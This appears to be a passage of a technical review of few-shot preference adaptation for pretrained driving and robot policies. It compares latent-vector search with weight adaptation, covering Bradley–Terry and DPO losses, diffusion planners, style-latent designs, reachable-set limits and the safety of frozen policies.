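# Few-shot preference adaptation of pretrained policies through latent space search

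## The problem and its basic terms

Few-shot preference adaptation means fitting a trained control policy to one person's tastes, using a small number of that person's judgments about which of two behaviours is better. The problem arises in robotics and automated driving, where engineers can train one general model on many recordings, but training a separate model for every user is impractical. Some methods change the model itself, while others leave it as it is and search for a value of an extra input that produces the behaviour the person wants.

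Suppose a car's driving policy keeps the car in its lane, obeys the signals and avoids collisions, but one passenger finds it too abrupt. She wants longer gaps to the car ahead and gentler braking, but she can't say how many metres or what deceleration limit she would like. She is willing to watch perhaps twenty pairs of short simulated drives and pick the better one in each. The problem is to use those twenty choices to adapt the policy so that it drives the way she likes, even in traffic that none of the pairs showed, while still driving competently.

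People seem to notice such differences. *Driving Like Yourself* (2026), a benchmark for personalised driving, found that the 50 participants in its study consistently preferred its personalised method to a baseline in both scenes tested. Researchers agree less on how to describe a person's preferences. *STAGE* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) treats driving style as a single continuous value that runs roughly from calm to aggressive. One scale would work well enough for the passenger above, since long gaps and soft braking tend to go together, but probably not for someone who wants long gaps and brisk lane changes. *Drive My Way* (2026) separates a user's lasting preferences from short-term instructions, because a person who normally likes a gentle ride may want a faster one when late for a train.

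### Policies, latent vectors and weights

A policy is a rule that maps what a robot or car observes to what it does. The notation π_θ(a|s) is the probability that the policy takes action a in situation s, where θ is the policy's weights, the numbers (often millions) that training adjusts. A pretrained policy has already been trained on offline data, which consists of recordings collected earlier that the learner cannot extend by trying things out. Offline training avoids costly or risky interaction with the world. The recordings often don't include scores. When they don't, the policy learns to reproduce the whole mixture of cautious and hasty drivers in them.

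A conditioned policy, π_θ(a|s,z), takes one more input, the latent vector z, which is a short list of numbers that changes the policy's behaviour without changing its weights. With one z the car might stay three seconds behind the car ahead, and with another it might tailgate. *Latent Embedding Adaptation for Human Preference Alignment in Diffusion Planners* (Ng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses 16 numbers in its main experiments.

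Latent adaptation fits a user by choosing the latent z while keeping the policy weights θ frozen. Weight adaptation changes some or all of θ, or changes the weights of a separate scoring model and then uses that model to retrain the policy. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) also counts as weight adaptation, although it leaves the original weights fixed and trains small added matrices.

The reachable set is everything the frozen policy can do as z varies, and latent adaptation cannot go beyond it. If no z produces the gap the passenger wants, collecting more comparisons will not reveal one, and only changing the policy's weights can help.

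A short z is attractive partly because a few preference answers provide little information. Twenty choices between two options can distinguish at most 2²⁰ cases, about a million. With perfectly chosen questions and no mistakes, that would be enough to pick one of two levels for each of 16 numbers, but nowhere near enough to set millions of weights individually. This limit does not rule out adapting the weights, because weight adaptation starts from weights that already work and usually stays close to them.

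### From comparisons to utilities

A preference comparison is a person's judgment that one of two shown behaviours is better. People waver when two behaviours are close, so nearly all the methods assume that the answers are partly random. The usual assumption is the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each behaviour a utility u and makes the chance of preferring A to B a logistic function σ of the difference:

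P(A preferred to B) = σ(u(A) − u(B)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(u(A) − u(B))))

Suppose a drive with long gaps has utility 1.5 for the passenger and a drive with short gaps has utility 0.5. The difference is 1, so under the formula she chooses the long gaps 73% of the time. She would choose them 88% of the time if the difference were 2, and 50% if the utilities were equal. Adding ten to both utilities doesn't change these percentages, so comparisons can reveal only differences in utility. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) compares the scale to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings predicts who wins.

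If all twenty of the passenger's comparisons had a utility difference of 1, about five of her answers would go against her own utilities. That error rate does little harm in a large dataset, but it is serious with only twenty answers, because a flexible model can fit the five wrong answers as readily as the other fifteen. Under the formula, the error rate also approaches zero as the utility difference grows, whereas real people still make some mistakes. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed a 10% chance that the person answers at random, which limits the predicted probability of any preference to 95%.

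### Two routes from comparisons to behaviour

The older method trains a reward model, a function r that scores behaviour to reproduce the person's comparisons. If τ⁺ is the preferred trajectory (a sequence of situations and actions) and τ⁻ is the rejected one, training minimises the average of −log σ(r(τ⁺) − r(τ⁻)), which is the Bradley–Terry formula with r in place of the unknown utility. Reinforcement learning, meaning trial and error in the environment or a simulator, then changes the policy until its behaviour scores highly under r.

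Later versions maximise the expected reward minus a penalty, which is β times the KL divergence between the new policy and a reference policy π_ref, normally the policy before adaptation. The KL divergence measures how far the new policy's probabilities have moved from those of π_ref. The penalty is used because a reward model is accurate only near the behaviour it was trained on. Christiano and colleagues saw a similar problem when they gathered all their comparisons at the start of training. In the video game Pong, their agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to extremely long rallies.

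Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, removed both the separate reward model and the reinforcement learning. Their method, DPO, rests on a known solution to the penalised problem just described: the best policy is proportional to π_ref(τ|s) · exp(r(τ)/β). One can solve this for r, which gives β log(π(τ|s)/π_ref(τ|s)) plus a term that depends only on the starting situation s. That term is the same for both trajectories in a pair, so it cancels when one puts r into the Bradley–Terry formula. What remains is a loss on the policy itself:

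L_DPO(θ) = −E[ log σ( β log(π_θ(τ⁺|s) / π_ref(τ⁺|s)) − β log(π_θ(τ⁻|s) / π_ref(τ⁻|s)) ) ]

Training starts with π_θ equal to π_ref, so both ratios are 1 and the implied preference is 50%. Each update makes the preferred trajectory more likely and the rejected one less likely, with larger updates for pairs that the policy currently ranks incorrectly.

The constant β sets how much the policy has to move to express a given preference. For a 73% preference, the expression inside σ must equal 1. With β = 1, the odds of τ⁺ against τ⁻ must rise by a factor of 2.7 over the reference policy, and with β = 0.1 by a factor of about 22,000. A small β therefore allows a few answers to move the policy far from the reference. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) correctly describes the KL constraint as implicit in the reference model, but β determines how tight that constraint is.

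DPO was designed for language models, where the prompt is the situation and the answer is the trajectory. It is normally used to adapt weights, but its loss can be minimised over other variables too. *Preference Goal Tuning* (Zhao, Lian and colleagues, 2024) freezes the policy and minimises the same loss over a latent vector. Which loss to use and what to adjust are therefore separate choices. Published methods often differ in both, so a difference in their results may come from either or both.

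### Diffusion planners

Several of the methods use a diffusion planner as the pretrained policy. Janner, Du and colleagues (2022), in *Planning with Diffusion for Flexible Behavior Synthesis*, introduced the design under the name Diffuser. A diffusion planner produces a whole trajectory at once, as an array with one column for each time step and a state and an action in each column. In training, a program takes a recorded trajectory, picks a noise level k at random, and adds Gaussian noise ε to get a corrupted version τ_k. A neural network ε_θ then has to predict the noise. In the conditioned version it also receives z, and the loss is the squared error:

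L(θ) = E[ ‖ε − ε_θ(τ_k, z, k)‖² ]

The planner starts from an array of pure noise and removes some of the predicted noise, step by step, until a plausible trajectory is left. At each step it overwrites the first state with the car's actual state, so the plan begins where the car is. The car carries out the first action, and the planner starts again.

The influence of z on the plan can be turned up with classifier-free guidance, which Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, developed for images. During training the condition is randomly replaced by an empty symbol ∅, so that one network learns to predict noise both with and without it. During generation the planner combines the two predictions:

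ε̂ = (1 + v) · ε_θ(τ_k, z, k) − v · ε_θ(τ_k, ∅, k)

With v = 0, this is the ordinary conditioned prediction. A larger v exaggerates whatever distinguishes z from average behaviour and makes the samples less varied. Classifier guidance, an older alternative, trains a separate scoring model and uses its gradient to adjust the plan during generation. *Diffusion-Based Planning for Autonomous Driving with Flexible Guidance* (2025) uses this method to steer a car's planner towards safe or user-preferred styles, and tests the planner on the public nuPlan benchmark and on 200 hours of delivery-vehicle driving.

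The noise-prediction error depends smoothly on z, so an optimiser can adapt the model by adjusting z alone while holding θ fixed. Preference inversion, the method of Ng and colleagues, is based on this. DPO needs an approximation before it can be applied to a diffusion model, because the model is trained on a bound on the log-likelihood and the exact value is not available.

### How few is few-shot

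The term "few-shot" covers a wide range of dataset sizes. Ng and colleagues test 10, 25, 50 and 100 comparisons. Marta, Holk and colleagues (2025) say in *FLoRA* that robot preference datasets usually contain a few hundred to a few thousand comparisons, and report that their own method often needs fewer than 100. Hejna and Sadigh (2022), in *Few-Shot Preference Learning for Human-in-the-Loop RL*, use "few-shot" for a twentyfold reduction in comparisons relative to an earlier algorithm. They report that the earlier algorithm needs 25,000 comparisons to learn to open a drawer, and a twentieth of that is still 1,250. The reduction also depends on earlier labels, because they had first trained their reward model on comparisons from ten other tasks.

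Papers also count feedback in different units. Zhao and colleagues collect about a hundred trajectories, keep the best and the worst, and pair them anew in each round of training. Fifty good and fifty bad trajectories would make 2,500 possible pairs from only a hundred judgments, so a count of one hundred does not mean the same amount of feedback in their work as in Ng and colleagues' work.

The burden on the person making comparisons is mostly time. Contractors working for Christiano and colleagues took three to five seconds per comparison on clips of one or two seconds, and the experiments took between 30 minutes and five hours of human time. At that pace, twenty comparisons would take under two minutes. A preference about following distance probably needs longer clips, since a second or two of motorway driving shows very little braking, and a hundred comparisons could then become tedious.

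### What a preference label records

Papers on this subject use "preference label" for judgments of quite different things, and much of the disagreement about how well the methods work arises because experiments used different kinds of label.

The passenger's answers reflect taste, since both drives in a pair are competent and another passenger might reasonably choose the other one. Ng and colleagues collected labels of this sort from three people, who each compared 100 pairs of walking styles for a simulated two-legged robot. All the walks earned a high reward. The three people also wrote down what they were looking for, and one wanted gentle hopping with moderately fast strides.

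Most published results come from simulated users, which are programs that answer comparisons using a known scoring rule. In the main experiments of Ng and colleagues, the rule is the task's own reward, so the simulated user prefers whichever of two recorded segments has the higher return. The method in these experiments is therefore recovering a hidden reward that is the same for every user. Ng and colleagues note that this setup favours high reward over diversity and may not capture practical use.

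In other work, the label separates success from failure. Zhao and colleagues adapt a robot arm's policy to tabletop tasks by preferring successful attempts to failed ones. In Minecraft, they prefer the attempts that earned the most reward, for instance by collecting more wood. Their method also allows human labels. The base policy must already succeed some of the time, since otherwise there are no good attempts to prefer.

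Success on one of these tests is weak evidence of success on the others. A method that recovers a task reward may only have taught the policy to walk better, and a version that ignored the individual user would pass the same test. That version would not help the passenger, whose car already drives well. Labels for success and failure can't distinguish her two drives either, because both arrive safely. Adapting to a preference can also make a policy worse at the task. Marta and colleagues trained a reward model for closing a drawer, then fine-tuned it on 200 simulated preferences for closing the drawer from the right. The adapted model gave high scores to only a narrow range of behaviour, and a policy trained on it learned to avoid the left side at the expense of closing the drawer.

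A simulated user can have preferences, as this one did, and testing with such a user is closer to the passenger's case than testing on task reward. But simulated answers are still more regular than real ones. Marta and colleagues imitate human error in their simulation benchmarks by giving the wrong label about 10% of the time, whereas a real person may err more on hard pairs or change her mind halfway through.

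Christiano and colleagues provide the best direct comparison of human and simulated answers in these sources, having run the same tasks with both. On simulated robots, human labels ranged from half as efficient as simulated ones to equally efficient, except on one task where they were clearly better, apparently because the instructions told people to prefer a robot that stood upright. On Atari games, human labels were usually similar or slightly worse, and in Qbert the agent trained on them never got past the first level. People judged a shared task using written instructions, so these results probably understate how much users with different tastes would vary.

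Testing whether a method works for new people requires held-out users. A held-out user is a real or simulated person whose data was not used in pretraining or in tuning the method. The passenger is a held-out user because she gets into the car after the engineers have finished the policy.

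## How pretraining creates a latent space, and what behaviour it contains

The search for a passenger's latent vector can succeed only if the frozen policy meets two conditions. Nearby vectors must produce similar driving, because otherwise her opinion of one vector gives no information about its neighbours. Some vector must also produce the driving she wants. Before she answers any questions, pretraining has already determined whether the policy meets both conditions.

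A policy learns to use z only if z helps it predict what the driver did, so it would learn to ignore random numbers attached to each recording. To help, z must contain something that can't be inferred from the current traffic situation, such as whether this driver tends to tailgate. Methods for building a latent space differ mainly in where that information comes from.

### Summaries of a trajectory

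Ng and colleagues take the information from the recording itself. Their planner learns to remove noise from a short segment of a trajectory, and z is a summary of the full trajectory from which the segment came. They assume that each preference goes with a set of similar trajectories, so they want similar trajectories to receive similar vectors. An encoder f computes the summary in four steps:

1. A fixed mask hides part of the full trajectory. Without it, the encoder could copy the segment into z, and z would describe a few particular seconds instead of a manner of moving.
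2. A feed-forward layer g turns the state and action at each time step into as many numbers as z has. Training adjusts this layer, so nobody has to decide in advance which features of the movement matter.
3. Mean pooling averages the results over time. This limits how much z can reveal about when things happened, and it gives a vector of the same size for recordings of any length.
4. A sigmoid, the same function σ as in the Bradley–Terry model, squeezes every number to between 0 and 1. A new user brings no recording to encode, so the search must start from a guess, and the bounds provide a sensible range for it.

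With n unmasked time steps, the whole calculation is roughly

z = σ( (1/n) · Σ_t g(s_t, a_t) )

The encoder and the planner train together on the noise-prediction loss, with f's output in place of z. This training uses no rewards or style labels. The encoder keeps whatever helps the planner reconstruct the hidden segment, which means anything that differs between recordings and stays fairly constant within one. This includes driving style, but also the type of road and the weight of the car.

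Averaging also gives the same vector to two drives that contain the same moments in a different order, so z can't represent a wish for the car to start gently and become brisker as the trip goes on.

Versions with 2, 4, 8 and 32 numbers worked nearly as well as the usual 16. This is probably because the test used task reward, which is a single quantity. Two numbers may be enough to recover task reward but not to represent the tastes of many different passengers.

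Ng and colleagues examined how the encoder had arranged its space by encoding 1,000 random trajectories from each dataset and plotting them with t-SNE, which places points on a page so that close neighbours stay close. They coloured each point by its score. In datasets that mix mediocre and expert recordings, trajectories with low, medium and high scores formed separate clusters. In datasets with a continuous range of scores, the colour changed smoothly across the plot. The encoder received no scores, so this is good evidence that it grouped similar behaviour together.

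The plots are weaker evidence about preferences. Two equally fast walks with different gaits would have the same colour, so the plots can't show whether the latent space separates them. t-SNE also distorts large distances, so clusters that a straight line separates in a plot may not be linearly separable in the 16-dimensional latent space. Finally, the plots only include vectors encoded from recorded trajectories, so they can't show how the planner would behave if a search gave it a vector that no recording produced.

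Many vectors in the latent space correspond to no pretraining episode. Halving the range of each of a vector's 16 numbers divides the space into 65,536 cells. Ng and colleagues pretrained on 750 walking episodes for their test with real people. If that model also used 16 numbers, with one vector per episode, the episodes could occupy at most about 1% of the cells. In the other cells, the planner's behaviour depends on how well the network generalises.

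### Spaces built around style

Other methods use extra training tasks to guide what the encoder captures as style. In *MAVERIC*, Schrum, Sumner and colleagues (2023) recorded 30 people in a driving simulator and represented each driving style with three numbers, which were learned together with the network's weights. The network uses these numbers and the surrounding traffic to predict the driver's speed, following distance and lane changes. It also uses the three numbers to predict the driver's score on a questionnaire about aggressive driving. This extra task creates a direction in the latent space along which the predicted score rises, so engineers can shift a person's three numbers along it to make the car drive more aggressively or more cautiously.

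In a second study, Schrum and colleagues froze the network and fitted vectors to 24 new drivers from their own driving. Shifting a vector by 15 points on the questionnaire's 11-to-55 scale produced driving that participants rated as more or less aggressive, as intended. But the minimum distance to the car ahead didn't change significantly along this direction, which Schrum and colleagues suggest was because participants could always overtake instead of following. The distance did change when the vector moved at right angles to this direction. Reducing aggression in this space might therefore do little for a passenger who wants longer gaps.

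Some participants did not want a car that drove as they did. More than 20% preferred the more aggressive version, and more than 25% preferred the more cautious one. A vector fitted to a person's own driving is therefore only a rough guide to what they want as a passenger.

Nemlekar, Ramirez Sanchez and Losey, in *PECAN*, let people choose a style directly, by moving a slider or clicking on a square. For this to work, they want the space to have two properties. Consistency means that one value of z gives the same style in every task. Monotonicity means that the style changes in one direction as z increases. If style(k, z) is the style that results in task k, the conditions for a single dimension are:

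style(k, z) ≈ style(k′, z) for all tasks k and k′

(z − z′) · (style(k, z) − style(k, z′)) ≥ 0 for all z and z′

The network has one encoder for the task, another for the style, and a decoder that rebuilds the trajectory from both. People label only the extremes. For instance, they mark the most defensive motorway drive and the most defensive intersection crossing as alike. A classifier trained on these labels pushes opposite extremes into opposite corners of the latent space, and in practice the intermediate styles fall between them.

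In the driving simulation, the labels kept the vectors consistent across situations. A version without labels was about as monotonic as the full design, but it gave drives with the same style different vectors on the motorway and at the intersection. A version with labels for intermediate styles was consistent but less monotonic.

In a study with ten people, users of the clickable square needed 6.1 clicks on average to reach a target driving style, and users of a comparison-based method needed 7.2 questions. The difference was not statistically significant, and the comparison method was given the relevant features, speed and distance, in advance. However, people can't explore 16 dimensions by eye as they can a square.

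Two methods from 2026 build the ordering into training. In STAGE, Liu and colleagues learn a style value V(x, a) for taking action a in situation x. They use the Bradley–Terry loss, but the winner of each comparison is the more aggressive action rather than the one a person preferred. To save labour, they make the comparisons with a scoring rule. The score rises with speed and throttle. When another vehicle is within 20 metres, it also rises with closeness to that vehicle and distance from the lane line. The user then sets a slider between −1 and 1.

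A second latent captures variation unrelated to aggression, such as the steering needed to get round a roundabout. It comes from a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses its input into numbers resembling Gaussian noise, and the system holds these numbers at zero during driving. In 20 random simulated scenes, STAGE safely completed 92.1% of the distance on average, while a version without the second latent completed only 62.1%, which suggests that a style scale works better when the network can represent other variation separately.

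Robledo, Torres Galaz and colleagues (2026), in *TacStyle*, compress each robot demonstration into a single number and train a policy to imitate the demonstration given that number. Their additional loss turns the first condition for a successful search into a training target:

L_prop = E[ ( |z_i − z_j| − β · d(ξ_i, ξ_j) )² ]

Here d(ξ_i, ξ_j) is the average distance between the states of two demonstrations at matching times, and β is a learned scale. If one pair of demonstrations differs twice as much as another pair, its values of z should be twice as far apart. People only need to describe the two extremes. When the user types a request, a language model picks a value between them.

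The loss made little difference in a simulated wiping task, where the demonstrations differed only in the height of the robot's hand. It reduced the error substantially when a real robot folded a T-shirt, using 15 demonstrations at three levels of tightness. A language model wrote the test requests, so no human users took part. The method also depends on data in which trajectories differ mainly in the behaviour of interest, because the distance d counts every difference between them. In a driving dataset, two equally calm drives would be far apart if one went round a bend and the other went straight.

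### Goal and prompt embeddings

A policy that follows instructions already has an input that changes its behaviour. A language model converts a command such as "fold the cloth firmly" into an embedding, typically hundreds or thousands of numbers, and the policy learns to imitate recordings that match the command. Some policies use the embedding of a goal instead, and Zhao and colleagues tune a goal embedding. The supervision is a description of each recording, which usually specifies the task but not how it was done.

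Robledo and colleagues compared their one-number scale with policies conditioned on text. When every style in the training data had a description, the text policies were about as accurate as the scale. When only the two extremes had descriptions, the text policies were the least accurate of the methods tested. The researchers also asked a text policy several times in a row to fold "a bit more loosely than before". Its folds soon settled at one tightness, close to where they settled after repeated requests to fold more tightly. A variant that received a description of the previous fold had the same problem.

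A plot of the embeddings suggests why, since it shows the commands for tight, moderate and loose folds in no clear order. The plot shows only two of many dimensions, from one small experiment, so the commands could be ordered in the others. Still, this kind of training does not require a vector halfway between two commands to produce halfway behaviour. A search that varies each number in the embedding freely can also reach vectors that no sentence would produce, and the policy was not trained on those.

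### The starting noise of a diffusion policy

A diffusion policy turns random noise w into an action, so w serves as a latent even if nobody designed it as one. If denoising is deterministic, the same situation and the same noise always give the same action, so choosing w determines the action. *Steering Your Diffusion Policy with Latent Space Reinforcement Learning* (Wagenmaker, Nakamoto and colleagues, 2025) uses this in a method called DSRL, which freezes the diffusion policy and trains a much smaller policy to pick w. DSRL doesn't need style labels, an encoder or access to the diffusion policy's weights.

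The noise has as many entries as the action. In π0, a robot policy with 3.3 billion weights, one action is a sequence of 50 steps with 32 numbers each, so the noise has 1,600 entries. A search need not vary all of them independently.

DSRL also chooses a new latent each time the policy acts. Ng and colleagues can describe a user with the same 16 numbers for a whole trip, whereas DSRL has to learn a rule that maps every situation to a noise vector. Learning such a rule takes a lot of feedback, and DSRL learns it by reinforcement learning from task rewards rather than preferences. On a real robot arm, success at putting a cube in a bowl rose from 2 in 10 attempts to 9 in 10 after about 40 practice episodes. With π0 as the frozen policy, success at switching on a toaster rose from 5 in 20 to 18 in 20 after 80 episodes. These experiments show that a frozen policy can contain much better behaviour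 than random noise usually produces, although they did not test user preferences.

Different noise vectors often lead to nearly the same action, especially where the demonstrators all behaved alike. One version of DSRL takes advantage of this by learning how good each action is and assigning that value to all the noise vectors that produce it, which roughly halved the practice needed on one simulated task. The same overlap limits personalisation, because changing the noise changes the action very little where the demonstrators all did the same thing.

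Researchers disagree about what happens when the search picks unusual noise. Wagenmaker and colleagues argue that a normally trained diffusion policy produces only actions like those in its data, whatever noise it receives. Simsir and Oguz (2026), in *Lagrangian Perturbation Diffusion Steering*, report evidence against this from HalfCheetah, a simulated running task in which DSRL chose longer and longer noise vectors as it trained, and performance fell. The policy had been pretrained only on noise from a standard Gaussian distribution, in which a vector with d entries has a length close to √d. The experiment allowed lengths up to 100, which would be typical only for a vector with 10,000 entries.

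Simsir and Oguz have the stronger argument, since training guarantees nothing about inputs it never included. But their evidence is a correlation on one task, averaged over three runs, and the frozen policy may not be the only cause. In the version of DSRL that shares values between noise vectors, the value estimate is trained only on Gaussian noise. The small policy then searches for the noise with the highest estimate, and that estimate could be wrong far from the Gaussian samples. The experiment also doesn't show how DSRL would perform with a tighter limit on the length of the noise vectors.

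Their own method, LP-DS, draws ordinary noise ε and learns a small shift Δ that depends on the situation s and on ε:

w = ε + Δ(s, ε), with E[ ‖Δ(s, ε)‖² ] ≤ δ

If the shift varies only slightly with ε, half its average squared length approximates the KL divergence between the new noise and the original Gaussian. The limit δ, which is 0.35 in most of the experiments, therefore works much like the KL penalty in weight adaptation. An adjustable penalty grows when the average exceeds δ and shrinks when it doesn't. Simsir and Oguz report returns up to 25% higher than those of earlier methods, along with more varied actions.

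| Latent | Size | What shapes it | Human supervision in pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectory summary (Ng and colleagues) | 16; 2 to 32 tried | Noise-prediction loss | None |
| Driver vector (Schrum and colleagues) | 3 | Predicting speed, gaps and lane changes | A questionnaire for each driver |
| Style map (Nemlekar and colleagues) | 1 or 2 in the user studies | Rebuilding trajectories | Labels for extreme styles |
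| Aggressiveness scale (Liu and colleagues) | 1, plus a second latent held at zero | Imitation and comparisons | A hand-written scoring rule |
| Proportional scale (Robledo and colleagues) | 1 | Imitation and distances between trajectories | Labels for two extremes |
| Prompt embedding | Typically hundreds or more | Language-model training, then imitation | A description of each recording |
| Starting noise (Wagenmaker and colleagues) | Same as the action | The diffusion policy's ordinary training | None |

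### What the reachable set leaves out

If Z is the collection of vectors that the search may use, the reachable set is

R = { π_θ(·|·, z) : z ∈ Z }

R contains one policy for each allowed vector. If the method can choose a new latent at every decision, as DSRL does, the set is far larger. With two possible vectors and 100 decisions, keeping one vector throughout gives 2 ways of driving, while choosing again at each decision gives 2¹⁰⁰, though many of these may look alike. Making Z larger also enlarges R, but mostly by adding behaviour from vectors unlike any in pretraining.

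It can be hard to tell whether a behaviour is in the set. In one simulated manipulation task that Wagenmaker and colleagues tested, the frozen policy never succeeded with random noise but succeeded 88% of the time after steering, so the set already contained the right behaviour. In two other tasks, the success rate was zero both before and after steering, which could mean that the behaviour was missing or that the search failed to find it.

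Suppose every driver in a dataset stayed about one second behind the car ahead, with slight variations, and the passenger wants three seconds. The latent space may well have a direction in which gaps get longer, but the policy has learned that direction only over a narrow range. Moving z further along it might produce three-second gaps, or it might make the car stop for no reason. Robledo and colleagues tested seven wiping styles after training on five, which shows that a policy can produce styles between the recorded ones but is not evidence that it can go beyond them.

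The most encouraging results also come from datasets that researchers deliberately made diverse. Liu and colleagues told their drivers to use a wide range of styles. Four of the drivers recorded by Schrum and colleagues were professionals who drove aggressively, cautiously and in their own way. Ng and colleagues generated their 750 walks with an algorithm designed to find many different good solutions. Recordings of ordinary commuters could easily be less varied.

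A method that picks a new latent at each decision might work somewhat better here. Even hasty drivers sometimes leave a long gap, perhaps behind a lorry on a wet road, and such a method could produce that behaviour more often. A single fixed z would help only if some drivers had been cautious for a whole recording. If the behaviour is missing altogether, new recordings could supply it. PrefPI, a weight-adaptation method, aims to produce behaviour outside the reachable set.

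A latent can also mix style with road type. Liu and colleagues use a rule in which raw speed raises the aggression score, so a relaxed motorway drive at 110 km/h can score higher than a reckless drive at 60 km/h through a residential street. They acknowledge that the same style value may seem more aggressive in some scenes than in others, and that drivers might have to keep adjusting the slider. An encoder trained without labels, like that of Ng and colleagues, can have the same problem, because information about the road type helps to reconstruct the hidden segment.

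A vector fitted to twenty of the passenger's motorway comparisons may therefore partly represent motorway driving rather than the passenger's preferences, with unpredictable results when the car reaches a town. The experiments of Ng and colleagues couldn't have shown this, since each model learned a single task with a single simulated body. Nemlekar and colleagues address the problem directly with labels that connect similar styles across tasks, but somebody has to provide them. A simpler precaution would be to draw the passenger's comparisons from several kinds of road.

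The last difficulty is that different preferences can map to the same latent vector. On a scale from calm to aggressive, someone who wants long gaps and brisk lane changes ends up near the middle, as does someone who wants short gaps and gentle lane changes, so both get the same driving behaviour, which suits neither of them. Robledo and colleagues give "wipe firmly but slowly" as a request that their one-dimensional space cannot represent. Their distance loss can't fix this. For any three points on a line, the two shorter distances add up to the longest, so three equally different behaviours cannot all be the same distance apart.

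More style dimensions would separate such passengers if the training data contained the combinations of levels. Liu and colleagues say they don't have enough data to learn several style dimensions at once. Four dimensions with five levels each give 625 combinations, and many of these will probably have no recordings.

### Whether a frozen policy is safe

Even if freezing the weights protects the policy's skills, it does not guarantee that personalisation is safe. The policy has learned to imitate real driving, and the user can only select among things it already does, but some of the behaviour in the reachable set may be dangerous. Ng and colleagues make a limited version of the argument for safety when they say that a frozen model needs no extra constraint to keep it close to the original. This is true of the weights, but changing z is supposed to change the behaviour.

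Some of the behaviour in the latent space is dangerous because the recorded driving was dangerous. Liu and colleagues wanted their data to cover a range of styles, including unprotected left turns made without slowing for oncoming traffic. A policy that imitates such driving well will reproduce it when given the corresponding z. Limits on how far z can move, such as the one in LP-DS, don't remove this risk, because the vectors that produce this behaviour are well inside the region that pretraining covered. Other vectors are risky because they lie outside that region. A policy can also fail with an ordinary vector. STAGE safely completed 92.1% of the distance, while a human expert completed all of it.

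Schrum and colleagues put the safeguards outside the learned network. The network only outputs a speed, a following distance and a moment to change lanes. Conventional controllers operate the car, keep the following distance within safety limits, and plan lane changes so that the car won't hit the vehicle in front. Unlike freezing the weights, this protects against a bad vector, but only for the hazards that the engineers thought to include. Their study used light traffic on a simulated two-lane road with a speed limit of 55 mph, and the participants' average speeds ranged from 54.5 to 78.6 mph along the aggression direction. A car that copied the fastest participant would keep a safe following distance while averaging more than 40% over the limit.

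A small latent makes it easier to test a policy before anyone uses it. If the latent is a single number, engineers can run the policy at a hundred settings in every simulated scene and block the settings that cause collisions. With 16 numbers, trying two levels of each takes 65,536 runs per scene, which is a lot of compute but possible in simulation. The same approach doesn't work for DSRL, where each newly trained noise rule amounts to a new policy and needs its own tests.

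## Fitting a user's latent vector by gradient descent

With the policy's weights frozen, fitting the passenger means finding the latent vector that agrees best with her answers. Gradient descent is the usual way to search. A program computes a loss from her comparisons, works out how the loss would change if each number in z changed slightly, and takes a small step that lowers it:

z ← z − η · ∇_z L(z)

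Here η is the step size. The calculation runs backwards through the whole network, as in ordinary training, but only z changes.

The loss matters more than the optimiser because it determines what the method infers from a user's answer. Of three published methods, one treats a preference as nearness to an ideal, another treats the winning clips as examples to imitate, and the third uses the DPO loss. The same answers can therefore produce quite different vectors.

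### Distance from an ideal trajectory

Kang, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Reward*, assume that people compare each trajectory with an imagined ideal and prefer the one that resembles it more. Their method, OPPO (offline preference-guided policy optimization), represents the ideal as a latent vector z*. An encoder turns every trajectory into a vector, much as in the planner of Ng and colleagues. If z⁺ and z⁻ are the vectors of the preferred and rejected trajectories, the loss is

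L_PM = E[ max( ‖z* − z⁺‖ − ‖z* − z⁻‖ + m, 0 ) ]

This is a triplet loss on z*, z⁺ and z⁻. It falls to zero, and the comparison stops influencing z*, when z* is closer to the preferred trajectory than to the other by at least the margin m, which Kang and colleagues set to 1. Otherwise, the comparison pulls z* towards z⁺ and away from z⁻.

OPPO is older than the frozen-policy methods and does not freeze anything. It alternates between two steps:

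1. It samples recorded trajectories and updates the encoder and the policy, so that the policy can reproduce each trajectory from its vector.
2. It samples comparisons and updates z* and the encoder with the triplet loss.

The comparisons therefore shape the latent space as well as the choice of a point in it. If the encoder had ignored a difference between trajectories that people care about, it can learn to separate those trajectories. But the space then reflects one set of preferences, which is a drawback for personalisation. A second user would need another training run, or would have to search a space shaped by the first user's preferences.

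In one ablation that comes close to latent adaptation, Kang and colleagues let the comparisons change only z*, while the encoder and policy learned from reconstruction alone. The total score over nine simulated-robot datasets fell by about 5%, from 717.7 to 679.8. Nearly half of the drop came from one dataset, and on two others this simpler version scored slightly higher. A latent space learned without preferences can evidently contain a good z*, at least when the simulated user's 50,000 answers favor high task reward. In t-SNE plots, the simpler version's space lost its visible structure on eight of the nine datasets, so a disordered plot does not mean that a search will fail.

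Kang and colleagues also gave the policy the vector of the highest-scoring trajectory in each dataset. Its total score was 581.9, well below the 717.7 it reached with z*, the vector found by the search. They describe z* as staying close to the vector of an expert's trajectory. This is true for most of the datasets, but in one for a simulated walker, about 93% of the recorded trajectories had vectors closer to z* than the expert's was.

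OPPO has not been shown to work with few answers. On a simulated hopping robot, its total score over three datasets fell from 283.1 with 50,000 comparisons to 254.2 with 1,000 and 250.9 with 500. Kang and colleagues call this robust, but on one dataset the score fell from 88.9 to 60.4 with 1,000 comparisons. With 500 it was 68.5 and varied widely between runs. Even 500 comparisons is 25 times as many as the passenger is willing to answer.

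### Imitating the winners

Preference inversion, the method of Ng and colleagues, keeps the pretrained planner fixed and treats the user's answers as two piles of clips. It fits one vector, z_w, to all the winners and another, z_l, to all the losers:

L(z_w, z_l) = E[ ‖ε − ε_θ(τ_k^w, z_w, k)‖² + ‖ε − ε_θ(τ_k^l, z_l, k)‖² ]

This is the pretraining loss, but gradient descent updates the vectors instead of the weights θ. Over many clips and noise levels, z_w approaches the vector with which the planner best reconstructs what the user chose. The term "inversion" comes from image generation, where it means searching for the latent vector that reproduces a given picture.

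To plan a drive, the planner combines three noise predictions at every step:

ε̇ = (1 + u) · ε_θ(τ_k, z_w, k) − u · ε_θ(τ_k, z_l, k)

ε̂ = (1 + v) · ε̇ − v · ε_θ(τ_k, ∅, k)

The second line is ordinary classifier-free guidance. The first line uses the same idea to push the plan away from what the user rejected. The engineers choose u and v, so neither depends on the user's answers.

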